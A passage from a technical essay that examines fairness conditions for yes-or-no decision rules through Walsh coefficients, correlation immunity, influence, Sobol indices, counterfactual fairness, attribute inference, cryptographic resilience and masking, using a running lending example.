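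The guidelines never had the force of a statute. The EEOC (2026) says in its 2026 regulatory plan that it can issue binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. The guidelines' future is now also in doubt, because the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in an opinion of June 9 that the EEOC's interpretations, including the guidelines, "embrace an unconstitutional reading of Title VII". The Justice Department said in its announcement that the guidelines had pressured employers to engage in racial discrimination, because employers could be liable for unequal outcomes whatever their likely intent.

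According to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), the opinion does not amend Title VII, and private and state-law disparate-impact claims remain available.

The EEOC also plans to rescind the guidelines themselves. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to a later article in the National Law Review. The EEOC says in its summary that the change would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply the guidelines. The law firm Ogletree notes that the agenda describes the agency's plans and does not change existing law. In October, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposed rescission had gone to the White House for review. The four-fifths rule therefore remained in place at that point, but federal enforcement was unlikely.

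A case on disparate-impact liability that is on its way to the Supreme Court could bring a larger change. Law360's *Employment Authority* suggests that it may have effects across employment law. The inequality |c({i})| ≤ c(∅)/9 remains a usable measure of closeness to parity whatever happens to the rule, but employers may soon have less legal reason to apply it.

### Sobol indices

Engineers who study complicated computer models measure how far an output depends on each input. *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues, 2021) applies these measures to fairness. One of them, the Sobol index, is the share of the output's variance that a set of inputs S accounts for. It is calculated by averaging the output for each combination of values of the inputs in S, then dividing the variance of those averages by the total variance of the output.

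For a decision rule with uniform inputs, the average output of a group is its acceptance rate, which the coefficients on subsets of S determine. By Parseval's theorem, the variance of those rates is the sum of the squared coefficients on the nonempty subsets. The variance of f is c(∅)(1 − c(∅)), so

Sobol index of S = Σ_{∅≠T⊆S} c(T)² / [c(∅)(1 − c(∅))]

The index is 0 exactly when all groups that S defines have the same acceptance rate, and 1 when S alone determines the decision. If S is the set of protected inputs, an index of 0 is equivalent to the restricted condition. If S contains a single input, the index equals the square of that input's ordinary correlation with the decision.

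In the lender's rule, the variance is 1/4, and each nonzero coefficient other than the one on the empty set has a square of 1/16. Sex and income each have an index of 1/4, and self-employment has an index of 0. Sex and self-employment together have an index of 1/2, because the coefficient on that pair adds another 1/4.

Bénesse and colleagues use the product of two independent protected attributes as an example of intersectional unfairness. The index is 0 for each attribute alone and 1 for the two together. Apart from how the attributes are coded, this product is the same rule as the one that accepts black men and white women.

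An auditor can thus summarise any number of intersections in one figure, but a low figure can accompany total exclusion. The following rules all have two equally large groups and an acceptance gap of 10 points:

| The two groups' acceptance rates | Lower rate as a share of the higher | α·β | Sobol index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 0% | 0% | 0.025 | 5.3% |
| 55% and 45% | 82% | 0.025 | 1.0% |
| 100% and 90% | 90% | 0.025 | 5.3% |

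The first rule rejects everyone in one group, yet group membership explains only about 5% of the variance in decisions. Most of the variance lies within the favoured group, where nine in ten applicants are also rejected. When the groups are equally large, Kearns and colleagues' product depends only on the gap, so it is the same for all three rules. Of the three, only the first violates the four-fifths rule.

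The Sobol index is the same for the first and third rules because exchanging acceptances and rejections leaves it unchanged. The same exchange can change the result of the four-fifths rule. Under the third rule, every rejected applicant comes from the same group, which would be serious if rejection meant losing a home or being refused bail. A ratio of rates is most informative when it compares rates of the rarer outcome, whether that is acceptance or rejection. All these measures agree when the coefficient is exactly zero, but an auditor who allows a tolerance has to choose among them.

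Bénesse and colleagues also consider the total Sobol index of an input, which adds the squared coefficients on every set that contains it, including sets with unprotected inputs. For sex in the lender's rule, the total index is 1/2, twice the ordinary index. They define intersectional fairness as the protected attributes jointly having no influence on the output. A total index of zero for one protected attribute does not guarantee this, although they state that it does for any combination that includes the attribute. For example, a rule that accepts all white applicants and no black ones has a total index of zero for sex, but race and sex together have an index of 1.

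The claim is correct for interactions alone, since a total index of zero for sex means that the coefficient on every set containing sex is zero. Parity across all intersections of race and sex would follow if both attributes had total indices of zero. That condition is much stronger than parity, because changing an applicant's race or sex could then never change the decision, whatever the applicant's income and other features.

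## Why zero correlation does not mean the attribute is unused

An acceptance gap compares groups, so it does not show whether a particular woman would have received a different decision as a man with the same income and job. A rule can accept women and men at the same rate and still give every applicant a decision that depends on their sex.

### Influence

The influence of input i on a rule f is the probability that flipping input i, with the others held fixed, changes the decision, when all rows of the truth table are equally likely. O'Donnell introduces influence through elections. The inputs are votes, and a voter's influence is the chance that their vote decides the result. In terms of Walsh coefficients,

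Inf_i(f) = 4 · Σ_{S∋i} c(S)²

where the sum runs over every set S that contains i.

To derive this, fix the other inputs and let D_i f be the decision when x_i = +1 minus the decision when x_i = −1. The difference is +1 where the value +1 wins acceptance, −1 where it costs acceptance, and 0 where it makes no difference. In the Walsh expansion of f, the terms without x_i cancel and the others double:

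D_i f(x) = 2 · Σ_{S∋i} c(S)·χ_{S∖{i}}(x)

The square of D_i f is 1 exactly where a flip changes the decision, so its average is the influence. By Parseval's theorem, this average equals the sum of the squared weights, which gives the formula. O'Donnell's version has no factor of 4 because he codes decisions as +1 and −1, which doubles the coefficients.

In the lender's rule, the sets that contain sex and have nonzero coefficients are {3} and {1,3}, each with coefficient 1/4. The influence of sex is therefore 4·(1/16 + 1/16) = 1/2. This matches the rule, in which sex decides the outcome only for the self-employed.

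The average of D_i f, without squaring, is the acceptance gap 2c({i}). Let a be the share of cases in which changing attribute i from −1 to +1 turns a rejection into an acceptance, and b the share in which it does the reverse. The gap is a − b and the influence is a + b, so a gap of zero means only that a and b are equal, and the influence can still be positive.

| Rule and input | Helps (a) | Hurts (b) | Acceptance gap | Influence |
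|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's rule: being a man | 50% | 0% | 50 points | 50% |
| Lender's rule: being self-employed | 25% | 25% | 0 | 50% |
| Accept black men and white women: being a man | 50% | 50% | 0 | 100% |

Self-employment helps men with low incomes and hurts women with high incomes, and the two effects cancel. The rule in the last row, the XOR of race and sex, has a coefficient of size 1/2 on the pair, so each attribute has an influence of 4·(1/4) = 1. This means that changing any applicant's sex would reverse the decision. Lecture notes from Princeton give the same influence for a parity rule on any number of inputs.

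*Exploiting Product Distributions to Identify Relevant Variables of Correlation Immune Functions* (Hellerstein, Rosell and colleagues, 2009) calls an input relevant if flipping it changes the output in at least one row of the truth table. Many algorithms that build decision trees choose inputs by their "gain", which is proportional to the square of the acceptance gap. Every input to a correlation-immune function has zero gain, so these algorithms can't tell relevant inputs from irrelevant ones, even with the whole truth table. An auditor who screens attributes one at a time by their acceptance gaps has the same problem.

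Hellerstein and colleagues analyse a remedy called skewing, which reweights the data so that the inputs are no longer evenly split. For instance, if 70% of applicants are black, the XOR of race and sex accepts 70% of men and 30% of women. They prove that, given the full truth table, one round of random skewing finds a relevant input with probability 1. An auditor who can run the rule can test an attribute more directly by flipping it and comparing the two decisions.

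### Used and correlated

A rule uses an attribute if the attribute's influence is above zero. Use and correlation can occur in all four combinations:

| | Decision correlated with sex | Decision uncorrelated with sex |
|---|---|---|
| Sex used | The lender's rule | Accept black men and white women |
| Sex unused | Accept high incomes, where men earn more | Accept high incomes, with uniform inputs |

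An unused attribute can be correlated with the decision only if the inputs are not uniform. If a rule ignores input i, D_i f is zero everywhere, so every coefficient on a set containing i is zero, including c({i}). With uniform inputs, this means the decision is uncorrelated with i, but real applicants' inputs are not uniform. If 60% of men and 40% of women have high incomes, a rule based only on income has a 20-point gap between the acceptance rates of men and women.

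The requirement that a rule not use the attribute is called unawareness. With uniform inputs, it is stronger than zero correlation, but in a real population neither implies the other. Stanford University describes unawareness as the easiest check and the hardest to defend. It is easy because an auditor only has to read the list of features.

A lender can also use sex deliberately and with good intentions while keeping its decisions uncorrelated with sex. Where men earn more, it could accept the better-paid half of each sex. Acceptance rates would then be equal, but some of the accepted women would be rejected if they were men with the same income. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) notes that the most accurate predictor that satisfies parity typically has to use the protected attribute. Influence therefore does not distinguish a correction for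 unequal incomes from arbitrary treatment.

Influence can also be measured on a real population. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes an Unfairness Score, the fraction of people whose predicted label would change if only their demographic information changed. For the lender with one self-employed applicant in ten, the score for sex is 10%, while the influence of sex over the truth table is 50%.

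### Individual fairness

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) proposes that a rule should treat similar people similarly. Someone must first specify a distance d(x, y) between every two people, from 0 (alike for the purpose at hand) to 1 (completely different). The rule may be randomized, but its probabilities of accepting x and y may differ by at most d(x, y). If the rule is not randomized, each probability is 0 or 1, so any two people less than 1 apart must receive the same decision.

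If two applicants who differ only in sex are at distance 0, individual fairness requires sex to have no influence. The XOR of race and sex gives the two applicants in every such pair different outcomes, so statistical parity does not imply individual fairness.

The reverse implication does hold when the inputs are uniform and the distance ignores sex. Men and women then have the same mix of other features, so each man can be paired with a woman at distance 0. More generally, Dwork and colleagues prove that the largest acceptance gap an individually fair rule can have between two groups is their Earthmover distance. This is the smallest average distance over all ways of matching one group to the other.

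This approach then depends on the distance. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and they call its availability one of the most challenging parts of their framework. A good distance may take group membership into account. In one example, the most talented students in a minority go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while in the majority the reverse is true. An organisation that recruits economics students from both groups will then pick the wrong members of the minority because it ignores group membership.

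### Counterfactual fairness

Flipping one input in a truth table leaves the others unchanged, but if a person had been of another race, they might also have grown up in a different neighbourhood and gone to a different school. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) requires that the decision would have been the same if the person had belonged to a different group and everything affected by that difference had changed too.

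"Counterfactual Fairness" gives the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. People of a certain race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than others. An insurer that sets prices by car colour alone satisfies unawareness but overcharges that race. In a linear model, the preference for red is X = αA + U, where A is race and U is aggressiveness, so the insurer can recover aggressiveness as X − αA and base the price on it. If a driver's race were different, X and αA would shift by the same amount and the price would stay the same. The counterfactually fair price therefore uses race, and changing a driver's race while holding car colour fixed would change the price.

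Even with uniform inputs, counterfactual fairness depends on causal relationships that cannot be identified from data. Suppose a lender accepts exactly the applicants with high incomes, and that sex and income are distributed like independent fair coin flips. In one world, sex has no effect on income. In another, each person has a hidden trait U, also an independent fair coin flip, and has a high income exactly when sex and U match. The two worlds produce the same data, and even an experiment that randomly assigned sex could not distinguish them. In both, men and women have equal acceptance rates, and sex has no influence in the lender's rule. But in the second world, if any applicant's sex had been different, their income and the lender's decision would have been the opposite.

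Silva (2024) makes this point with a normally distributed feature in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, a reply to Rosenblatt and Witter's *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022). Demographic parity is another name for statistical parity. Rosenblatt and Witter prove that counterfactually fair rules satisfy it, assuming that the hidden traits are independent of the protected attributes. Silva accepts this for the basic definition of counterfactual fairness, but not for variants that allow some causal paths from the attribute to the decision.

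Rosenblatt and Witter argue for the converse, that any rule satisfying parity is counterfactually fair. They declare the rule's output to be the hidden trait, which stays the same when the protected attribute changes. Silva objects that a mathematical construct is not a cause, and the XOR of race and sex shows why he is right. Rosenblatt and Witter's construction makes this rule counterfactually fair with respect to sex, but only in a causal model where changing an applicant's sex would also change the applicant's race. They say they are free to choose the causal model, and they acknowledge that the converse can fail once someone else has specified it.

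*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that anyone using counterfactual fairness must first decide which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes one close to the actual world. Measuring influence doesn't require this choice because every other input is held fixed, but that poorly describes how race or sex affects a person's life.

### Monotone rules and scorecards

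For many rules in common use, the gap between zero correlation and non-use disappears. A rule is monotone in input i if changing x_i from −1 to +1 either never turns an acceptance into a rejection or never turns a rejection into an acceptance. In the first case b = 0, so 2c({i}) = a = Inf_i(f). In the second case a = 0, so 2c({i}) = −b = −Inf_i(f). Either way,

|c({i})| = ½ · Inf_i(f)

For non-monotone rules, |a − b| is at most a + b, so |c({i})| is at most half the influence. Proving this inequality is an exercise in *Problem Set 2* (Rothvoss, 2025).

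When inputs are uniformly distributed, a rule that is monotone in a protected attribute is uncorrelated with it only if the attribute never affects the output. Hellerstein and colleagues describe monotone functions as the opposite extreme from correlation-immune ones, because every relevant input of a monotone function is correlated with the output.

Scorecards are monotone in every input. A scorecard gives points for each answer and accepts applicants whose total reaches a cutoff, which makes it a linear threshold rule:

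accept when w1x1 + w2x2 + … + wnxn ≥ t

Changing x_i from −1 to +1 changes the total by 2w_i, so this change can only help if the weight w_i is positive and only hurt if it is negative. *Partial Information Decomposition of Boolean Functions* (2020) calls functions with this property unate. Waldorp, Marsman and Borsboom (2020), in *Reliability of decisions based on tests*, observe that much grading takes this form and that psychiatric diagnoses may too. A hiring test with a pass mark also does.

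Suppose a credit scorecard gives 40 points for a high income, 40 for a steady job and 5 for being a man. With a cutoff of 45, sex decides the outcome for everyone who has exactly one of the other two qualifications. If all combinations of the three attributes are equally common, that is half of all applicants, so 5 points out of 85 produce a gap of 50 percentage points between men's and women's approval rates. With a cutoff of 80, the 5 points never change the outcome and the gap is zero. A nonzero weight therefore does not prove that an attribute affects any decision.

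Each item's influence falls slowly as a test gets longer. Suppose an employer counted sex as one of 25 equally weighted yes-or-no items and passed candidates with at least 13 points. Sex would decide the outcome when the other 24 items split evenly, which happens with probability C(24,12)/2^24, or about 16%. The acceptance rates of men and women would therefore differ by about 16 percentage points.

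When the inputs are uniform, requiring zero correlation with a protected attribute adds nothing beyond unawareness for ordinary credit and hiring scores. If the gap in acceptance rates is zero for each protected attribute separately, the scorecard uses none of them, so intersectional groups also have equal rates. But if a lender demanded correlation immunity for all inputs, including income, the scorecard could use none of them and would have to accept everyone or no one. To use an attribute without being correlated with it, as the XOR rule does, a classifier needs interactions between inputs, which decision trees and neural networks can represent but a simple sum of points cannot.

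The proof works whenever the groups being compared have the same mix of other features, even if the inputs are not uniform and those features are correlated with one another. Real groups often differ in that mix. A scorecard that omits sex can then produce a large gap between men and women, while one that gives women extra points to offset lower incomes can produce no gap.

### Errors and true outcomes

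None of these criteria depends on whether an applicant would have repaid. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women would repay. The table compares a perfectly accurate rule with two rules that each accept 50 men and 50 women. Each pair of figures lists men first.

| Rule | Accepted who repay | Accepted who default | Acceptance rates | Share of repayers accepted | Share of defaulters accepted |
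|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly accurate | 60, 40 | 0, 0 | 60%, 40% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| Parity, careful selection | 50, 40 | 0, 10 | 50%, 50% | 83%, 100% | 0%, 17% |
| Parity, careless selection of women | 50, 20 | 0, 30 | 50%, 50% | 83%, 50% | 0%, 50% |

The perfectly accurate rule violates parity by 20 percentage points. The other two rules satisfy parity exactly but have unequal error rates. One disadvantages men who would repay, and the other disadvantages women who would repay.

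A lender might want equal error rates as well as equal acceptance rates. Suppose a rule accepts a share t of repayers and a share u of defaulters in each group. If a share p of a group would repay, its acceptance rate is pt + (1 − p)u, so the gap between groups with shares p and q is (p − q)(t − u). When p and q differ, the gap is zero only if t = u, so repayers are no more likely to be accepted than defaulters. With t = 90% and u = 10%, the groups in the table would have acceptance rates of 58% and 42%.

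Calibration raises a similar conflict for rules based on scores. If scores are calibrated within each group, each group's average score equals the share who would repay, here 60% and 40%, so the averages differ. Giving up parity does not remove every conflict. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves that calibration, equal average scores for repayers in both groups, and equal average scores for defaulters in both groups can all hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups' repayment rates are equal. This applies whether an algorithm or people produce the scores.

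### The dispute over statistical parity

Dwork and colleagues argue that parity is an inadequate definition of fairness. A firm could satisfy parity but deliberately choose unqualified members of a minority, as in the careless row of the table, and later cite their failures as a reason to discriminate. An advertiser could show an advertisement equally often to both groups but choose minority members who are likely to want the product and majority members who are not. Exposure would satisfy parity, but clicks would be strongly correlated with group membership.

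Dwork and colleagues also describe what can go wrong without parity. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the population, and a lender offers worse terms to people with low credit scores, who include 90% of the minority and 10% of the majority. Treating similar people similarly permits this. But a hostile lender could make the worse offer insulting, driving away nearly all the minority while keeping most of the majority. For such cases, they propose a compromise that requires parity and similar treatment within each group, but relaxes similar treatment between groups.

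Another argument for parity is that it requires no outcome records, which can be biased. Kusner and colleagues discuss arrest data, which show more crime where there are more police. Suppose that 20% of people in each of two areas commit an offence, and that police catch half of the offenders in the first area and a quarter in the second. The recorded rates are then 10% and 5%. A rule that predicted these records perfectly would have error rates of zero in both areas when measured against them, but parity would rule it out because it would flag twice the share of people in the first area.

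Even accurate repayment records can't show whether parity is fair. Kusner and colleagues consider an applicant who defaults after a prejudiced employer turned them down for a job. A lender who correctly predicts the default makes the applicant bear the cost of the employer's discrimination. Parity would spread some of that cost to lenders and other borrowers. Whether that is fair depends on why repayment rates differ and who should bear the consequences, which the truth table doesn't show either.

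## Reading the condition as a limit on what a decision reveals

Independence is symmetric, so if an applicant's sex doesn't help to predict the decision, the decision doesn't help to guess the applicant's sex. The condition that equalises acceptance rates therefore also limits what an outsider can infer about an applicant from the decision, for example when a colleague hears that someone got a loan.

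With uniform inputs, Bayes' rule turns Walsh coefficients into the outsider's probabilities:

P(x_i = +1 given acceptance) = 1/2 + c({i}) / (2c(∅))

In the lender's rule, the coefficient on sex is c({3}) = 1/4 and c(∅) = 1/2, so three quarters of accepted applicants are men. The coefficient on self-employment is zero, so half of accepted applicants are self-employed, the same share as among all applicants.

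### Zero mutual information

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another on average. For a decision f and a set S of inputs it is

I(f; x_S) = Σ P(f = y, x_S = a) · log2 [ P(f = y, x_S = a) / (P(f = y)·P(x_S = a)) ]

where the sum runs over both decisions y and all patterns a. It is zero exactly when f and x_S are independent. Lecture notes in *2014 PhD Summer School in Discrete Mathematics* (Ellingham, Meszka and colleagues, 2014) define correlation immunity this way: a function has order m if its output has zero mutual information with every set of at most m inputs.

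Seberry, Zhang and Zheng (1994), in *On Constructions and Nonlinearity of Correlation Immune Functions*, describe a correlation immune function as one whose output "leaks no information about its input values". This holds only for sets of up to m inputs. All the inputs together determine the decision, so a balanced rule reveals exactly one bit about the full combination.

The lender's decision carries 0.19 bits of information about the applicant's sex. Mutual information is an average, so, like the Sobol index, it can be low even for a rule that accepts 10% of men and no women. If the two groups are equally large, that rule's decision carries only 0.05 bits about sex, although every acceptance reveals that the applicant is a man.

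### Resilient functions and leaked keys

In 1985, two groups of cryptographers independently studied functions with several output bits and an opponent who knows some of the inputs. *The Bit Extraction Problem or t–Resilient Functions*, by Chor, Goldreich and colleagues, describes a game in which a user picks a function from n bits to k bits. An adversary who knows the function then sets any t of the inputs, and fair coin tosses set the rest. The function is (n,k,t)-resilient if all 2^k outputs are equally likely whatever the adversary does. With k = 1, this is resiliency of order t. Bennett, Brassard and Robert reached an equivalent definition in *How to Reduce your Enemy's Information*, and their full paper appeared in 1988.

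Both groups wanted to extract a secret key from one that had partly leaked. Suppose two people share a secret key of n bits, and an eavesdropper has learned t of them, but they don't know which. If each applies the same resilient function to their copy, they get the same shorter key, about which the eavesdropper knows nothing. For a three-bit key with one leaked bit, the function (x1⊕x2, x2⊕x3) works, where ⊕ is XOR. If the eavesdropper knows x2, for example, the two outputs are still as random as two independent fair coin tosses, because x1 and x3 are unknown.

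The guarantee assumes nothing about the t known bits, which the eavesdropper may even choose. The other n − t bits must be independent and uniformly random, given everything the eavesdropper knows. Correlation immunity makes the same assumption about the inputs outside S, so the protected attribute need not be evenly split. For example, suppose a rule accepts only black men and white women. If 70% of applicants are women and half of each sex are black, the decision reveals nothing about sex. If instead the sexes are equally common and 70% of each are black, 70% of accepted applicants are men.

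An eavesdropper who knows more than t bits may still learn nothing. In *Just how resilient are they?*, Martin and Sunar analyse a function from 16 bits to 5 that is resilient up to t = 7. If the eavesdropper knows 8 bits in random positions, the output is still perfectly random in 99.8% of cases. This falls to about 90% with 10 known bits and 62% with 11. These figures assume that the remaining bits are independent. Martin and Sunar note that specific dependencies between inputs can cause significant failures, but don't analyse that case in detail.

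Knowing a combination of input bits can also reveal more than knowing one of them. In the three-bit example, an eavesdropper who learns only whether x1 and x2 match has learned the first bit of the new key. Bennett and colleagues prove that for every fixed function, some single bit of information about the input reveals something about the output. They therefore choose the function at random after the eavesdropping, which makes the expected leak very small but not zero.

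### Observers with side knowledge

People who learn of a decision often know other things about the applicant. The parity of n inputs is correlation immune of order n − 1, but anyone who knows the decision and n − 1 of the inputs can calculate the last one. Under the rule that accepts black men and white women, an observer who hears that a black applicant got the loan knows that the applicant is a man.

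More generally, suppose the observer knows the inputs in a set K and wants to know x_i. Among applicants with the known values a, the acceptance rates for x_i = +1 and x_i = −1 differ by

2 · Σ_{T⊆K} c(T∪{i})·χ_T(a)

With uniform inputs, this observer therefore learns nothing about x_i from the decision exactly when c(T∪{i}) = 0 for every subset T of K, including the empty set. If K is empty, this condition is statistical parity. If K contains all the other inputs, it is unawareness, meaning that the rule ignores x_i. Under correlation immunity of order m, the condition holds for every observer who knows at most m − 1 other inputs.

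The table gives the average information about x3, the applicant's sex, that the decision adds for four observers.

| Observer already knows | Lender's rule | Parity of the three answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither other answer | 0.19 bits | 0 bits |
| Income | 0.31 bits | 0 bits |
| Self-employment | 0.50 bits | 0 bits |
| Both | 0.50 bits | 1 bit |

Under parity, the first three observers learn nothing about sex from the decision, but the fourth can determine it exactly. The figures in the last row equal the influence of sex on each rule, because once the other answers are known, the decision reveals the applicant's sex if changing it would change the decision, and otherwise reveals nothing about it. So if a rule uses an attribute, then for some values of the other answers, the decision reveals that attribute to an observer who knows them, however high the rule's order of correlation immunity.

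When a rule ignores sex, an observer who already knows all its inputs learns nothing more about a person's sex from the decision. An observer who knows less can still learn something from it, because some of those inputs may be proxies for sex in a real population. Observers can also use proxies to infer information about sex that nobody disclosed to them.

### Several decisions about one person

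A second decision can supply the missing knowledge. Suppose a bank offers a loan when x1⊕x2⊕x3 = 1 and a credit card when x2⊕x3 = 1, where x1 is the protected attribute. With uniform inputs, each decision is independent of x1, and the credit card rule does not take x1 as an input. But anyone who sees both decisions can recover x1, because it equals their XOR. The decisions match when x1 = 0 and differ when x1 = 1.

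A guarantee for several outputs must therefore cover their joint distribution. Chai, Wang and colleagues (2019) give the standard test in *New Characterizations for the Multi-output Correlation-Immune Boolean Functions*. A function with k outputs is correlation immune of order m exactly when the XOR of every nonempty subset of its outputs is correlation immune of order m. Kurosawa, Satoh and Yamamoto state the same test for resiliency in *Highly Nonlinear t-Resilient Functions*. For the bank, the test applies to the loan rule, the card rule and their XOR, and the XOR fails at order 1.

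The test works for the same reason that independence from a set of inputs requires an equation for every subset. If the k outputs are coded as ±1, the average products of the outputs in each nonempty subset together determine the joint distribution. Two groups therefore have the same joint distribution exactly when all 2^k − 1 averages agree.

The number of checks grows quickly. For 10 decisions based on 20 inputs, testing order 2 means checking 210 Walsh coefficients for each of 1,023 XORs, or 214,830 in all. Chai and colleagues reduce this to 2,100 by combining the 10 outputs into a single number and applying a complex-valued transform.

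Adding output bits also lowers the maximum order of resiliency. With 12 inputs, a single parity bit is resilient to order 11. Chor and colleagues prove that a function with n inputs and two output bits can be t-resilient only if t ≤ ⌊2n/3⌋ − 1, which is 7 for 12 inputs. When both outputs are XORs of inputs, the bound follows from counting the inputs in each output and in the XOR of the two. Each input appears in at most two of these three functions, so their input counts add up to at most 2n, and the smallest function has at most 2n/3 inputs. An observer who knows all of those inputs can calculate that function's value, so the order of resiliency must be lower than their number.

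A lender that checked only its decisions would miss any sensitive information revealed by its explanations of them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations of a model's predictions, describes experiments in which Duddu and Boutet inferred race or sex from explanations. Across four datasets and four types of model, explanations alone gave better guesses than predictions alone. The attack could work even when the designers had removed the sensitive attribute from the training data and the inputs.

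### Masking

Chip designers use the same mathematics to hide secrets, but they can supply the randomness themselves. To defend against attackers who measure power consumption, they use masking, in which the chip never handles a secret value directly. Masking of order d uses d uniformly random values to split the secret into d + 1 shares, so that any d or fewer shares are independent of the secret (*aLEAKator*, 2025). In Boolean masking, the secret is the XOR of all the shares.

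Kura and Takashima (2026), in *Formal Verification of Probing Security via Conditional Independence*, treat masking as a generalisation of the one-time pad, which encrypts a message by combining it with a random key of the same length. Cryptographers often define security by whether a simulator that lacks the secret could reproduce what the attacker sees. Kura and Takashima prove that, for masking, this definition is equivalent to a conditional independence statement. For a correlation-immune decision, the simulator can be a coin that comes up "accept" with probability c(∅). If the inputs are uniform, someone who knows at most m of an applicant's attributes could not distinguish the lender's decision from a toss of that coin.

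In the XOR of race and sex, race masks sex, but poorly, because applicants may not be evenly split by race and race is often visible to anyone who meets the applicant. A chip, by contrast, can draw a new mask each time and keep it secret.

Masking still slows encryption considerably. Carlet reports in *Some problems on Boolean functions posed by side channel attacks* that AES, a widely used cipher, takes under 4,000 processor cycles without masking and 100,000 with it. Drawing masks from a small fixed set can save resources in hardware. Carlet and Guilley proved that this resists attacks of order d exactly when the function that outputs 1 for masks in the set and 0 for all other values is correlation immune of order d. In *Theory of masking with codewords in hardware*, Bhasin, Carlet and Guilley (2013) show that 16 of the 256 possible byte values are enough masks to protect AES against one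 class of these attacks. A designer can use correlation immunity to decide which masks to include, but the chip must still choose among them at random.

### Attribute inference

In an attribute-inference attack, someone uses a model's output to work out a sensitive fact about a person. In an early example, researchers inferred patients' genetic markers using a model that recommended doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Studies of these attacks typically assume that the attacker knows every attribute except the target, and correlation immunity does not protect against such an attacker.

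*Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack of this kind on a classifier with a continuous sensitive attribute. The attacker knows the person's other attributes but sees only the predicted class. They submit the same record with different values of the missing attribute and keep the values that produce the observed prediction. Without a defence, the median length of the remaining range was 23.50. The paper's defence was to classify many noisy copies of each record and combine the results, so that small changes in the attribute were less likely to change the prediction. This increased the median length by about 27%, to 29.96, but the attacker could still rule out values outside the range.

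For a yes-or-no attribute, the same attack either reveals the value or leaves both values possible. With uniform inputs, the attribute's influence is the share of people whose value the attack reveals. The attack identifies the sex of half the applicants under the lender's rule, and of all applicants when the rule is the XOR of race and sex.

Parity is better suited to an attacker who sees only the decision. *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy* (2022) conjectures that group fairness protects sensitive attributes by making predictions indistinguishable across groups, and proposes to count an attribute as private if attacks do no better than random guessing. *Dikaios* (2022), which uses attribute inference to audit fairness algorithms, warns that a fair model's predictions may still differ enough between groups to reveal the attribute. This can happen when a model releases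 scores. Suppose half of men score 0.8 and half 0.4, while half of women score 0.6 and half 0.2. With a cutoff of 0.5, the model accepts half of each group, but every score reveals the applicant's sex.

An attack's success rate means little without a baseline. If 90% of applicants are men, guessing "man" every time is right 90% of the time, and learning a decision that is independent of sex does not change that figure. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) describes a prominent attack that reconstructed individual records from tables published by the US Census Bureau. A critic compared the attack with assigning people the majority race or ethnicity, and by that standard it demonstrated no vulnerability.

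### Differential privacy

Under differential privacy at level ε, replacing one person's data changes the probability of any result of a computation by a factor of at most e^ε. Developers usually apply it during training, where it limits each training record's influence on the model. As Jin and colleagues point out, this limit does not directly bound what a later prediction reveals about the person who asked for it.

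A lender could instead apply differential privacy to the decisions, using randomized response. Suppose it follows its rule's decision with probability 3/4 and reverses it with probability 1/4. Every applicant then has either a 75% or a 25% chance of acceptance, so changing any or all of their features changes the probability of each outcome by a factor of at most 3. This is differential privacy with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

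An observer's odds on any fact about the applicant can also change by a factor of at most 3. This holds whatever the observer already knows and however the population is distributed, because the lender supplies the randomness. If the underlying rule is parity and the observer knows every input but one, the decision raises their confidence about the remaining input from 50% to 75%, rather than to 100%. Two decisions with separate noise can raise it to at most 90%, whereas the bank's two exact decisions reveal x1 completely.

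Correlation immunity can eliminate the leak without adding noise, but only for observers with limited knowledge and when the other inputs are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Randomized response needs neither assumption, but this version reverses the decision of the lender's rule for one applicant in four.

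## What the condition costs in accuracy and in the choice of rules

Correlation immunity excludes most of the rules a lender might want, though it adds no noise to decisions. As the order rises, the remaining rules become algebraically simpler, until only parity and the constant rules are left. Even order 1 can make a rule much less accurate, because the decision cannot correlate with income or with sex.

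### Siegenthaler's inequality

With inputs coded as 0 and 1, every rule can be written in exactly one way as an XOR of products of inputs, where a product is 1 only if all its inputs are 1. The rule's algebraic degree, d, is the number of inputs in the largest product. The lender's rule is h ⊕ sh ⊕ sw, where s, h and w stand for being self-employed, having a high income and being a man, so it has degree 2. Parity has degree 1 however many inputs it uses, and a rule that accepts only people who answer yes to all n questions has degree n.

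Siegenthaler proved in his 1984 paper that a rule on n inputs with correlation immunity of order m satisfies

m + d ≤ n

and that a balanced rule with m ≤ n − 2 satisfies the stricter bound m + d ≤ n − 1. *Fast Algebraic Attacks and Decomposition of Symmetric Boolean Functions* (2009) gives both forms, along with the degree of the majority rule, which is the largest power of 2 that does not exceed n. The majority of five inputs therefore has degree 4. A balanced rule of order 1 on five inputs can have degree 3 at most, so the majority rule cannot have order 1.

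The proof works by counting accepted rows. The product of the inputs in a set T appears in the expression exactly when an odd number of accepted rows have a 0 for every input outside T. In a rule of order m, the accepted rows form an orthogonal array, so each pattern on any m inputs occurs in the same number q of accepted rows. If j inputs are outside T, with j < m, the number of accepted rows with a 0 for all of them is 2^(m−j)·q. This is even, so no product of more than n − m inputs appears. If exactly m inputs are outside T, the number is q. In a balanced rule q equals 2^(n−1−m), which is even when m ≤ n − 2, so products of exactly n − m inputs don't appear either.

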